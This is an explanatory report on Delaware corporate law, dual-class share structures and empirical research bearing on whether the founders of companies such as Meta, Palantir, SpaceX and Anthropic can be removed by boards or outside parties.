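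Ken Moelis took his investment bank public in 2014 and signed an agreement with the company that required his prior approval for many of the board's decisions. A Florida firefighters' pension fund later sued. Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024) reports that the Court of Chancery found that several of the terms, including the eighteen approval requirements, violated section 141(a), which puts a company's business under the direction of its board. Section 141(a) allows exceptions in the company's charter, but Moelis had put his vetoes in a contract. Shareholders can read a charter before they buy, and changing it requires a shareholder vote.

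The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision on 20 January 2026 without settling whether the terms broke the law. The fund had waited about nine years to challenge them, and had lost its right to do so under laches, a doctrine that bars claims brought after unreasonable delay (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). The defence worked because the court classed the terms as at most voidable, reasoning that the company could have put the same terms in its charter. Voidable terms stand until someone challenges them successfully, whereas laches can't save void terms, which never have any effect. The ruling restored the founder's veto rights (Bloomberg Government, *Moelis Founder's Veto Rights Restored by Delaware Top Court*, 2026).

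By then the legislature had answered the main question for new contracts. Section 122(18), added to the Delaware Code's *Powers* in 2024, allows a company to make contracts with current or prospective shareholders in which it promises to act, to refrain from acting, or to seek someone's approval first. It can also promise that its directors will act in a particular way. The board decides the minimum the company must receive in return, which may be as little as a shareholder's promise to do something. If the company breaks the contract, the shareholder has the usual contractual remedies. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* notes that the new section also applies to older contracts, but not to lawsuits that were already pending, so it did not decide the Moelis case.

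Under the section, a court won't enforce a contract term against the company if the term conflicts with the charter or if Delaware law would forbid it in a charter. For example, a company without a staggered board or cumulative voting couldn't promise a founder that shareholders could remove her as a director only for cause, because the VAALCO decision forbids that term in a charter. The section also doesn't excuse directors from their duties of care and loyalty when they sign or perform a contract.

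A dispute at Goosehead, a Texas-based insurance agency, shows how far such contracts can protect founders. *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026) describes the agreement that Mark and Robyn Jones and the other early owners made when the company went public in 2018. The board needed the group's approval to hire or dismiss the chief executive, a job Mark Jones then held. The group could also choose the nominees for a majority of the board. These rights lasted as long as the group owned 10% of the shares, so its members could sell most of their stock and still protect Mark Jones. In September 2022 the company made the Joneses' thirty-year-old son chief financial officer, and its shares fell by more than 21% in a day.

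After a shareholder sued, the founders' group gave up its veto over hiring and dismissal in a settlement that Laster approved in June 2026. The group kept other vetoes, but the board may now override them if it reasonably determines that its duties require this, an exception lawyers call a fiduciary out. Laster pointed out that the board is still less free than it would be without the contract, because the founders' group can go to court over whether the board's decision was reasonable.

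The statute that permits vetoes like these would also let a company promise a charity with one share that it will dismiss the founder as chief executive within a day of the charity's request. A fiduciary out, a clause that lets directors break the promise when their duties require it, would be risky here because directors who liked the founder could decide that their duties required them to keep her. Without one, directors might still refuse, arguing that no contract can make them harm the company. The charity would have a better case if the charter gave it the power to dismiss her directly.

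### What SB 21 changed for controlling shareholders

Delaware's courts have traditionally scrutinized deals between a company and a shareholder who controls it. Before 2025, a founder with control generally needed approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders for a court to defer to such a deal. Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025, requires only one of the two approvals for most of these deals. A controller who takes a company private still needs both, unless the deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

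The new rules are in section 144 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*. Suppose a founder with 60% of the votes asks her company to release her from a forfeiture clause worth $1 billion. A committee of two disinterested directors can negotiate and approve the release. If they know the relevant facts, act in good faith and aren't grossly negligent, other shareholders can't win damages or an injunction by claiming that she or the directors breached their duties. At a listed company, the law presumes that directors who meet the stock exchange's independence rules are disinterested. A challenger needs specific facts to overcome that presumption, and the fact that the founder nominated the directors isn't enough on its own.

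SB 21 also defines who counts as a controlling shareholder. A founder qualifies if she has a majority of the votes or the right to fill a majority of the board. Otherwise, she needs at least a third of the votes and enough authority over the company's management to have equivalent power. With 32% of the votes and no such right over the board, she wouldn't qualify, however much her colleagues deferred to her. The rules for directors and officers with a conflict of interest would still apply to her, but they also let disinterested directors approve a deal.

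The law preserves two kinds of lawsuit that matter for removal. Shareholders can still challenge a transaction for violating the charter or bylaws, so a committee's approval wouldn't protect a release that the charter prohibited. Courts can also still block devices intended to prevent a change in the board's membership. This second kind of lawsuit covers board seats and takeovers, and it is less clear whether it would help someone enforce a promise about the chief executive's job.

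Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged SB 21 after the company bought assets from its controlling shareholder for $117 million. He argued that the law took away powers the state constitution guarantees to the Court of Chancery, and that it cancelled existing claims. Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* explains that the law applies to past transactions unless a lawsuit was pending or complete by 17 February 2025. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to use the new approval procedures for deals with controlling shareholders.

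The legislature is therefore another source of uncertainty for anyone relying on a founder's promise. Amending Delaware's corporation law takes two-thirds of the members of each house (Jenkins 2026). Lawmakers reached that majority in 2024 to permit contracts like Moelis's, and again in 2025 to pass SB 21.

### Why an outsider should hold the promise

A founder might promise her company in writing to leave whenever an independent panel asks. But the panel hasn't signed the contract, so the founder can escape the promise by persuading the board to cancel it or by electing a board that will. Contract law sometimes lets outsiders enforce a promise made for their benefit, but the people who signed can usually change it until the outsiders have accepted or relied on it.

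A public benefit purpose has a similar weakness. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose. But under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, they owe no duty to the affected people or the intended beneficiaries, and neither group can sue over the balance. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. In a private company valued at $300 billion, 2% would be worth about $6 billion. The threshold is much easier to meet at a listed company, but the legal standard still favors the directors. If they are informed and disinterested, their decision satisfies their duties unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. Even if the shareholders won, that wouldn't by itself remove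 the founder.

Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to dissolve a company or to stop it from doing business its charter doesn't authorise. These powers don't include a general right to enforce a founder's promise, but a company can agree to specific obligations, as OpenAI did with two attorneys general in 2025.

A third party is most useful if the founder and the board need its consent to cancel the promise. It should sign the contract and own at least one share, so that it can make a voting agreement with the founder and a section 122(18) contract with the company. It should also have the right to ask a court to order the founder to leave, because a third party such as a charity loses no money when a founder stays in office, and damages might amount to almost nothing. The third party needs money for lawyers too, since the founder may have billions and the company may pay her legal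 costs.

SB 21 narrowed the records that shareholders can usually demand, but they can still demand contracts made under section 122(18). Shareholders with a proper purpose can therefore check whether the company has quietly released the founder. They may not be able to do anything about a release, so the third party needs a veto as well as access to the contract.

### A model clause

The strongest arrangement would combine a charter term with a contract signed by the founder, the company and an independent trust. In ordinary words, it might read:

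1. The trust owns one special share. That share alone elects and removes five of the company's seven directors, including whoever holds the founder's seat. The board must always have seven members.
2. The trust can dismiss the founder as chief executive by written notice, without giving a reason. The dismissal takes effect when the company receives the notice. The company can't rehire her for five years unless the trust agrees.
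3. The founder places her shares in a voting trust with a separate trustee. She tells the trustee how to vote until the notice arrives. For the next five years, the trustee votes them in the same proportions as the other shareholders vote theirs.
4. If the founder refuses to leave, an escrow agent gives a tenth of her shares to a named charity once a court confirms that the notice was valid. The company can't compensate her for the loss.
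5. Nobody can change or avoid these terms without the trust's written consent, whether by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion, a move to another state, a sale of the business, an issue of shares or otherwise.
6. The trust can ask a court to enforce these terms in its own name, and the company pays its legal costs as they arise.

The second term belongs in the charter because section 141(a) allows a charter to give the board's powers to someone else. A bylaw wouldn't be enough, since the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that let shareholders dismiss officers in Gorman v. Salamone (2015). The statute transfers the board's duties along with its powers, so shareholders who thought the dismissal reckless might sue the trustees. It is also unusual for a trust to hold a direct power of dismissal, so a founder would probably challenge it. If she won, the trust could still use the first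 term to replace five directors, who could dismiss her in the ordinary way.

The third term stops her from using her votes to reverse the decision. If she owns 60%, the owners of the other 40% decide how all the shares are voted on every question that the trust doesn't decide alone. Without the separate trustee, the trust might control both its own share and hers, which would make it the new controlling shareholder.

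The weakest point is that the trust can consent to changes. The clause has to allow some, because the company may need to merge or raise money in circumstances nobody foresaw. But trustees who can approve a sensible merger can also release the founder from all her promises. If she chooses the first trustees and they choose their successors, she may never face a trustee willing to refuse her. Requiring a second consent, perhaps from an attorney general, would make it harder for friendly trustees to release her, but also harder to fix a badly written clause.

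## Share classes that give founders the deciding vote

Few founders have signed anything like that model clause. At many large technology companies, the charter instead gives the founder's shares extra votes, so she controls elections to the board that could dismiss her. Forty-one percent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

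### How few shares a founder needs

Suppose a company has two classes of shares with the same right to dividends. Ordinary shares carry one vote each. The founder owns all the supervoting shares, which carry *k* votes each. If she owns a fraction *s* of all the shares, she has *ks* votes for every 1 − *s* votes that other people have. She has a majority when *ks* > 1 − *s*, which means

*s* > 1 / (*k* + 1)

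At ten votes per share, the most common ratio, she needs just over one-eleventh of the company.

The founder needs an even smaller stake if the company issues non-voting shares, for example to pay staff or buy other companies. If a fraction *n* of the shares is non-voting, the founder needs only (1 − *n*) / (*k* + 1) of all shares.

| Votes per founder share | Stake needed for a majority | Stake needed if half of all shares are non-voting |
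|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 2.4% |

Non-voting shares also let a founder raise money without giving up votes. In 2014 Google gave its shareholders one new non-voting share for each share they owned, so its founders could sell half their shares and keep every vote. Snap went further in 2017 and sold the public only non-voting stock (*Reading SpaceX's S-1*, unsigned analysis, 2026).

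Supervoting shares usually turn into ordinary shares when their owner sells them. This helps a founder keep control, even though it looks like a limit on her. Suppose she owns 20% of the company in ten-vote shares and all other shares have one vote, which gives her 71% of the votes. If her shares convert on sale, she can sell more than half of them before losing her majority, which happens when her stake falls to 9.1%. If the shares kept their ten votes after the sale, she would lose her majority at 14%.

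Conversion also gives the founder a larger share of the votes when other early shareholders sell. Suppose she owns 12% of the company and early investors own 8%, all in ten-vote shares, while the remaining shares carry one vote each. She has 43% of the votes. If the investors sell everything and their shares convert to one-vote shares, she has 58% without buying any shares.

### Palantir's adjustable shares

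A founder with ordinary supervoting shares can still lose control if she sells too many or if the company issues too much new voting stock. Palantir, a data and AI software company, removed most of that risk for its founders, Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel, when it listed in 2020. According to a filing in the Delaware Court of Chancery, they exchanged some of their ten-vote shares for a new type, Class F, on terms agreed with a committee of four independent directors.

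According to Palantir's *Description of Capital Stock*, Class F shares receive however many votes are needed at each vote to bring the founders' total to 49.999999%. If the founders' other shares carry *F* votes and everyone else's carry *V*, Class F receives almost exactly *V* − *F*. The table shows, in millions of votes, what happens when the company and then the founders sell one-vote shares to outsiders.

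| | Founders' other votes | Everyone else's votes | Class F votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| The company issues 1,000 million shares | 400 | 3,000 | 2,600 |
| The founders sell 100 million shares | 300 | 3,100 | 2,800 |

The founders have just under half the votes in every row. Dilution doesn't weaken them because Class F gains a vote each time an outsider gains one.

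Palantir's founders must keep at least 100 million shares between them, about a fifth of what they held in August 2020. That minimum was 4.2% of the company in February 2026, based on the share counts in Palantir's *Form 10-K*. It is a number of shares rather than a percentage, so if Palantir doubled its share count by selling new stock, 2.1% would be enough.

Outsiders can outvote the founders' 49.999999% only if practically all of them vote the same way. The main exception is a sale of the company, which needs 55% of all the votes, so the founders can't approve one alone.

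Palantir's board can dismiss Karp as chief executive, but he would keep his say over the founders' votes. Any two of the three founders can decide how the Class F shares are voted, so if Cohen and Thiel supported the dismissal, they could use those votes to protect the directors who made it. Karp is therefore removable if his co-founders agree, but this safeguard weakens as founders die or withdraw, and the last one left would control the Class F votes alone. In 2026, Anthropic's founders obtained a comparable voting share, fixed at 50.1%, which The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* likened to Palantir's.

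### Meta and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through conventional ten-vote shares. Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that he had 60.8% of the votes in April 2026, and its share counts imply an economic stake of about 13.5%. He could sell about 110 million shares, nearly a third of his holding, before losing his majority. If he sold nothing, Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion new one-vote shares, increasing its share count by almost half, to dilute him below 50% of the votes.

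Meta's board can legally dismiss Mark Zuckerberg as chief executive, because the company's officers serve at its discretion. Eleven of the twelve directors nominated in 2026 count as independent under stock exchange rules, and the lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, can call a special board meeting. But every seat comes up for election each year, and Zuckerberg has enough votes to fill them all, so he could reverse his dismissal at the next annual meeting.

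Alphabet, which owns Google and the AI company DeepMind, is controlled by its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. They gave up their executive jobs in 2019 but stayed on the board. In recent years they have together held slightly more than half the votes, mostly through ten-vote shares, but neither has had a majority alone. Outside shareholders can therefore remove one of them as a director only if the other agrees. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has no such protection, and neither does Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and runs it as an Alphabet employee.

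### SpaceX

Elon Musk is the founder, chief executive and chairman of SpaceX, which acquired his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and listed its own shares that June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus filed nine days before trading began, describes a charter under which he can be removed as director, chief executive or chairman only if holders of a majority of the Class B votes approve. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Musk owns more than 90% of them, so he cannot be removed without his own consent, as Axios noted in *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026).

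The term takes away the SpaceX board's power to dismiss Musk, whereas Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, although they could expect him to retaliate. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Reuters that the provision was "not common".

Musk also expected to hold about 82% of all votes after the offering. Roughly a fifth of the company's votes come from 1.3 billion restricted shares that he can vote now but will own outright only if he meets performance targets and other conditions. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, so they would fill five seats on a board of eight. They can remove the directors they elect at any time by written consent, and changes to Class B's rights need their approval.

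These powers depend on a majority of Class B rather than a majority of all votes, so the 9.1% threshold doesn't apply to them. Other people own fewer than 500 million of the roughly 5.6 billion Class B shares. Musk could therefore sell more than nine-tenths of his Class B shares, which would convert to ordinary stock, and still hold a majority of the class. If he also sold his ordinary shares, he would own less than 4% of SpaceX. He would no longer control the general vote, but he would still choose most of the board, and nobody could dismiss him without his agreement.

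Shareholders would also find it hard to challenge him in court. Under the bylaws, they need 3% of the shares to sue on the company's behalf, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price of $135 a share.

Other shareholders therefore can't outvote Musk at SpaceX, which now owns his main AI business. In January 2024, however, he said he didn't want that much power at Tesla.

### Sunset clauses

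A sunset clause is a charter term that ends special voting rights on a set date or when a specified event occurs. It could make a founder removable later, even if she isn't when the company lists. SpaceX's description of its shares doesn't include a sunset clause.

The simplest type sets a date for the founder's extra votes to end. Groupon listed in 2011 with a five-year limit, and its share classes merged into one in 2016. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large investors, recommends seven years. A date is easy to check and doesn't require anyone to judge the founder's performance, but it offers no help if she becomes reckless in the second year.

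An ownership sunset ends a founder's extra votes when her stake falls below a set level. These clauses can be weaker than they look. A founder with ten votes per share loses her voting majority when her stake falls to 9.1%, so a sunset at 10% barely shortens her control, and one at 5% doesn't shorten it at all. With twenty votes per share, the 10% sunset would matter much more, because without it she could keep control until her stake fell to 4.8%.

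Sunsets tied to a founder's death or incapacity stop control from passing to people investors never chose. SpaceX's Class B shares keep their ten votes each when transferred to family members and certain trusts. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't name who would take over Musk's votes if he died, so investors can't judge whether those people would be suitable.

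A departure sunset bears most directly on removal. Suppose a founder owns 15% of a company in ten-vote shares, which gives her 64% of the votes, and the charter ends the extra votes when she stops being chief executive. If the board dismisses her, her share of the votes drops to 15% at once, and she can't use her old majority to get the job back. She can still replace the directors before they dismiss her, so they would have to act without warning, as Allegro's board did against Klaassen. But if the clause covers only resignation and dismissal for cause, a founder whom the board dismisses for bad judgment keeps her extra votes.

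Founders and boards have changed sunset clauses before the clauses took effect. The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, would have ended founder Jeff Green's extra votes once the supervoting shares fell below 10% of the total. In 2020, as the shares neared that threshold, the company replaced it with an expiry date in December 2025. A narrow majority of the shares not affiliated with Green supported the change, and the Court of Chancery dismissed a challenge in 2022.

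At Facebook (now Meta), a departure sunset never took effect. In 2016 the company planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his wealth and keep control. In return, a board committee obtained a term that would have ended his control after he stopped leading the company. Shareholders sued to block the new shares, and Facebook abandoned the whole plan, including the sunset, in September 2017, a few days before the trial.

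If the board proposes extending a sunset on the founder's voting rights, a founder with a majority of the votes can usually approve the extension herself. Ordinary shareholders may not get a separate vote, since a Delaware company can argue that prolonging the founder's rights doesn't change theirs. A sunset is therefore a credible commitment only if the charter requires the other shareholders' consent to any delay.

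### The founders' case and the investors' reply

Founders argue that extra votes let them make long-term investments that impatient shareholders would stop. Page and Brin made this case when Google listed in 2004. Meta's board gives the same reason for keeping Zuckerberg's supervoting shares, and cites studies finding that unequal voting rights don't harm performance. Founders also want the protection from takeovers that these shares provide. A bidder who bought every Meta share that Zuckerberg doesn't own would have only about 39% of the votes.

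Institutional investors reply that people who bear most of the financial risk should have a matching say. The CII has supported one vote per share since 1985, and it repeated the argument in a letter to SpaceX three days before trading began (CII, 2026). Other investment officials had already objected to the share classes and the removal term (Fortune, 2026).

Bebchuk and Tel Aviv University's Kobi Kastiel argue that even investors who think Musk is the best person to run SpaceX should worry that he will take too much of the company's value for himself, lose his abilities with age, or spend his time elsewhere. They also point out that he can sell most of his stock without weakening his control, which would leave him with less reason to care about the share price. For example, a founder who owns 9.1% of a company bears only $9.1 million of a $100 million loss. If the decision that caused the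 loss earned her $20 million privately, she gains $10.9 million overall.

They write that Musk could take any business opportunity presented to SpaceX. That is too broad, because the charter makes an exception for opportunities offered to him expressly and solely in his role at the company. Their main argument doesn't depend on this point.

Meta's shareholders have repeatedly asked for equal votes per share. In 2026, NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan proposed a seven-year transition and said that 88% of outside shareholders had backed the idea the year before. Such proposals fail because Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. He had about 66% of the votes present at the May 2026 meeting (Meta, 2026), so a proposal with 88% of the remaining votes would have received only about 30% of the total.

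The founders' arguments justify protection against takeovers better than protection against dismissal. A company can resist a hostile bidder with a staggered board and still let its directors replace the chief executive. At SpaceX, Musk's votes already block any takeover he opposes, so for now the removal term mainly protects him from the board. It would matter more if he sold enough stock to lose control of the general vote.

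### Removable only by consent

The four questions give different answers at the four companies, even though each has founders with about half the votes or more.

| | Can the board dismiss the founder as chief executive? | Whose support would make the removal last? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Zuckerberg's |
| Alphabet | Neither founder holds the job | For a board seat, the other founder's |
| Palantir | Yes | The other two founders' |
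| SpaceX | No | Musk's |

Meta passes the test of legal power, but its directors have little reason to use that power when they know Zuckerberg can reverse the decision and replace them. Stock exchange rules on independence don't solve this, because a director can count as independent even if the founder's votes elected her. SpaceX fails that test, so its directors' willingness hardly matters. On permanence, both founders can block any charter amendment that would weaken their position. Unless a court intervenes, a founder with a majority of the votes can be removed only with her consent, which she can withdraw at any time before she leaves.

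A founder could make her consent to removal harder to withdraw by giving up her extra votes. If Zuckerberg converted all his supervoting shares into ordinary ones, his share of the votes would fall from 60.8% to about 13.5%, and the other shareholders could replace the board against his wishes.

The same step would do less at SpaceX. If every Class B share became an ordinary share, Musk would still have about 46% of the votes, including those from shares he hasn't yet earned. If holders of 60% of the other shares voted, he would cast 59% of the votes. If he converted only his own shares, the remaining Class B holders would gain the power to dismiss him and choose most of the board, despite owning less than 4% of the company. The charter also lets SpaceX issue new Class B shares to Musk, so he could get his extra votes back if the board agreed.

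## What studies of founder control and founder replacement found

Founders say that extra votes help their companies, and many institutional investors disagree. Economists have tested both views. They have also studied how often boards dismiss chief executives and how startups fare after replacing a founder. Almost all of this research measures shareholder returns, company valuations or dismissal rates rather than harm to the public, so it can't show whether a removable founder builds safer technology. It is more useful for judging whether overseers are willing to remove a founder, because it shows when they have removed people and what shareholders gained.

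Studies of founder control are hard to interpret because founders don't gain or lose control at random. Founders can demand extra votes when many investors want to fund their company, and they are more likely to lose their jobs when it is struggling. If companies with powerful founders do well, the founders' power may have caused the success, or investors may have granted that power because they already expected success. Economists call this problem selection. The better studies use changes in control that had little to do with the company's prospects.

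### Protection from removal and the stock market

*Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2003) is the best-known attempt to estimate how much entrenched management costs shareholders. It covered about 1,500 large American companies in the 1990s and listed 24 corporate rules and state laws that affect shareholders' power, such as staggered boards and limits on written consent. Each company got one point for every item that favoured its managers. The study then compared companies with five points or fewer, which it called democracies, with those that had fourteen or more, which it called dictatorships.

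From September 1990 to December 1999, an investor who bought companies with strong shareholder rights ("democracies") and bet against those with weak ones ("dictatorships") would have earned an extra 8.5% a year after adjusting for the usual measures of risk. Compounded over nine years, a gap that size would make one portfolio worth about twice as much as the other. The dictatorships also had lower profits and slower sales growth, and they made more acquisitions.

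Gompers and colleagues did not claim that the rules caused the difference, and other characteristics of the companies explained up to a third of it. Their index also gives every rule equal weight, although a staggered board protects directors more than the lack of a secret ballot does. They left out companies with dual-class shares because their voting arrangements varied too much to compare, so the study provides little evidence about a founder like Zuckerberg.

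Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, narrowed an earlier index to the six rules that seemed to matter most: staggered boards, limits on shareholders' power to amend bylaws, supermajority requirements for mergers and for charter amendments, poison pills (which let other shareholders buy cheap stock if a bidder acquires too much) and golden parachutes (payments to executives after a takeover). Companies with more of these rules had lower valuations, and their shares did worse from 1990 to 2003. Poison pills and golden parachutes mainly affect takeovers, so even the shorter index measures more than how hard it is to dismiss someone.

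*Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, 2013) found that the difference in returns was gone in 2000–2008, and concluded that investors had gradually learned to tell well-governed companies from badly governed ones. If that is right, investors now pay less for shares in a badly governed company, so they can earn an ordinary return on those shares even though the company is still worth less than it could be.

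Other researchers doubt that there was much to learn. In *Does Corporate Governance Matter for Equity Returns?*, Diavatopoulos and Fodor extended the sample and found that the relationship reversed. They trace part of the 1990s result to large companies and the Nasdaq bubble. *What Matters in Governance?* (2017), an article on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog, presents new evidence against the view that protecting managers from removal reduces a company's value. The 8.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what entrenchment costs shareholders today.

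### Companies whose founders have extra votes

Dual-class shares protect a founder much more than the rules in these indexes do, and they have become common at technology companies. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, reports in *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, up from 3 of 53 in 2014. He also compared the shares' performance over their first three years of trading with that of companies of similar size and valuation.

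| Companies that listed in 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return relative to similar companies |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | +18.6% |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | −2.4% |
| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | −12.1% |
| Other industries, single-class | 5,304 | −13.8% |

Selection could explain much of the gap in the technology figures, so they are weaker support for founder control than they look. Founders who can insist on extra votes tend to have the most promising companies. The two groups also listed at different times. According to Ritter's yearly counts, 37% of the dual-class technology companies listed between 2017 and 2021, compared with 5% of the single-class ones. About a fifth of the single-class companies listed in 1999 or 2000, around the peak of the dot-com bubble. Comparing each company with similar ones corrects for some of this, but probably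 not all. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder stays too long.

Comparing dual-class companies with each other avoids part of the problem. In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) compiled a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies, where insiders' votes and economic stakes differ enough to separate their effects. Companies were worth more when insiders owned a larger economic stake, and less when insiders held more votes. To deal with selection, they used characteristics that predict whether a company has dual-class shares, and assumed that these characteristics don't affect its value in any other way. Nobody can fully test that assumption.

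These results fit Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument that a controller with a small stake bears little of the loss from her own bad decisions. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) looked for such decisions at American dual-class companies from 1994 to 2002. It measured the gap between insiders' votes and their economic stake. A founder with 64% of the votes and 15% of the shares, for example, has a gap of 49 percentage points. Where the gap was wider, chief executives received more pay than their companies' circumstances explained, and a dollar of company cash was worth less to outside shareholders. The stock market also reacted worse to these companies' acquisitions, and the companies were less likely to abandon a deal after a bad reaction.

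The study plausibly explains how control without ownership can hurt investors. But insiders partly choose how much stock to keep, and those who expect trouble may sell more, so a small stake could be a result of a company's problems rather than their cause. The sample also ends two years before Google went public, so it includes few founders like those who now run large technology companies.

### Why the benefit may fade

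The case for founder control may be stronger at a young company than at an old one. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, followed American companies from 1980 to 2019. Dual-class companies had higher valuations than single-class ones when they listed, but the advantage tended to disappear as they aged, possibly because the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity gradually widened. But the study mostly compares different companies, so some other difference between the two groups might explain the pattern.

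Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, studied companies that changed their share structure, which let them compare each one with its own past. About 1,150 American companies had dual-class shares at some time between 1971 and 2022, and about 230 of these had started with a single class. They compared those 230 with companies that kept a single class. They measured valuation by Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by roughly what its assets would cost to replace. Tobin's q rose by 0.21 in the year of the change, stayed higher for about five years, and had returned to the comparison group's level by the tenth year. The companies that switched also obtained more patents, and that increase lasted.

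Investors seem to expect the benefit of dual-class shares to depend on the company's age. When companies no more than twelve years old announced that they were adopting dual-class shares, their stock rose an average of 2.9% more than expected. The reaction was 3.5 percentage points lower at older companies, making it slightly negative. Investors also reacted better when older companies announced that they were giving up dual-class shares than when younger ones did.

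This is the best evidence so far that founder control itself raises a young company's value. The two groups moved in parallel before the change, which makes it less likely that the switching companies were already improving faster. Still, a founder may ask for more votes just when she has a promising new plan, in which case some of the gain attributed to the votes would come from the plan. Companies that change their share structure after listing may also differ from those, like Meta and SpaceX, that listed with founder control.

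Kim and colleagues explain the pattern as a commitment problem. Shareholders want a founder to spend years on work that is valuable only inside the company, so they want to promise that she can keep her job. But once the work is done, they may gain by replacing her. She can foresee this, so she puts in less effort. Giving her extra votes makes the promise credible because shareholders then can't dismiss her.

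The cost is that she can take more and more for herself as she becomes entrenched, through perks or pet projects. In the model, the fraction of the company's cash flow that she diverts after *t* years is

*b* = *φ*(1 − e^(−*τt*))

where *φ* is the most she would ever take and *τ* sets how quickly she approaches it. Suppose *φ* is 30%, *τ* is 0.1, and job security makes her work hard enough to raise the company's cash flow by 20%. After one year she diverts about 3%, and shareholders still receive about 17% more than they would from a company that could dismiss its founder. After about eight years their advantage is gone. After twenty years she takes 26%, and they receive 11% less.

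The paper uses this reasoning to question sunset clauses, because a founder who knows that her extra votes will expire may work less hard from the start. It found that valuations fell for a time when companies without sunset clauses merged their share classes, but not when companies with them did. The paper infers that founders facing a sunset had already invested less effort, so there was less effort to lose. That is possible, but the evidence is indirect, and founders who accept a sunset clause may differ in other ways from those who refuse one.

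If the model is right, a founder and her investors may both prefer an arrangement that makes her hard to remove at first and easier to remove later. But she benefits more from control as the company ages, so she has less reason to give it up when investors most want it back.

### What happens when startups replace founders

Venture capital investors are the most likely overseers of a company before it lists, and they have often been willing to replace founders. Broughman and Fried (2020), in *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms that Go Public?*, examined more than 18,000 startups that first received venture capital between 1990 and 2012. Founders who were still chief executive when their company listed usually had little voting power, and only half of them kept the job for three more years. At the time of the first investment, a founder had a 0.4% chance of eventually having real control of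 a listed company for three years. The founders of Meta, Palantir and SpaceX are therefore very unusual, even among founders whose companies succeed.

Lew Cirne's experience at Wily Technology, a software company he founded in 1997, was more typical. In his first two years he hired experienced managers, raised two large rounds of venture capital and gave investors three of the five board seats. When Wily needed more money, the board decided the company also needed a chief executive with stronger business skills, and replaced him. His successor sold Wily for $375 million in 2006. Cirne admitted that he couldn't have achieved that sale himself, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his removal. At his next company, New Relic, he made sure to keep control of the board.

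Cirne's story comes from *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman 2017), which tests whether founders generally face the same choice between control and wealth. Wasserman surveyed 6,130 American startups between 2005 and 2012 and recorded whether a founder was chief executive and whether founders controlled the board. Each kind of control was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower. If the reductions compound, a startup worth $100 million with neither kind would be worth $61 million to $69 million with both. The association was strongest in startups at least three years old.

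Some startups answered the survey more than once, so Wasserman could compare each of them with itself over time. This rules out explanations based on fixed differences between companies, but not the possibility that a change in a startup's prospects affected both its valuation and the founder's control. For instance, a founder might keep control because no good investor wants to join.

Wasserman and Ritter studied companies at different stages and measured different things, so their results can both be true, even though Ritter found that technology companies with dual-class shares did better. A young startup that avoids outside investors may keep its founder in control but lack the money and experienced people it needs to grow. By the time a company goes public, a founder who still has control has usually raised the money anyway, often because investors were competing to get in.

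Wasserman's explanation also limits what his result implies for AI companies. Founders in his study gave up control in return for capital, colleagues and advice, which made their companies more valuable. A founder who gives a charitable trust the power to dismiss her gets none of these from the trust. She might gain the confidence of staff or customers, but Wasserman didn't measure that.

Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, come closest to measuring the effect of replacement. About 15% of the 11,929 venture-backed companies in their data, all founded between 1995 and 2008, replaced at least one founder. In a simple comparison, those companies were less likely to go public or be sold. But investors often replace a founder because a company is already in trouble, so this doesn't show that replacement harmed them.

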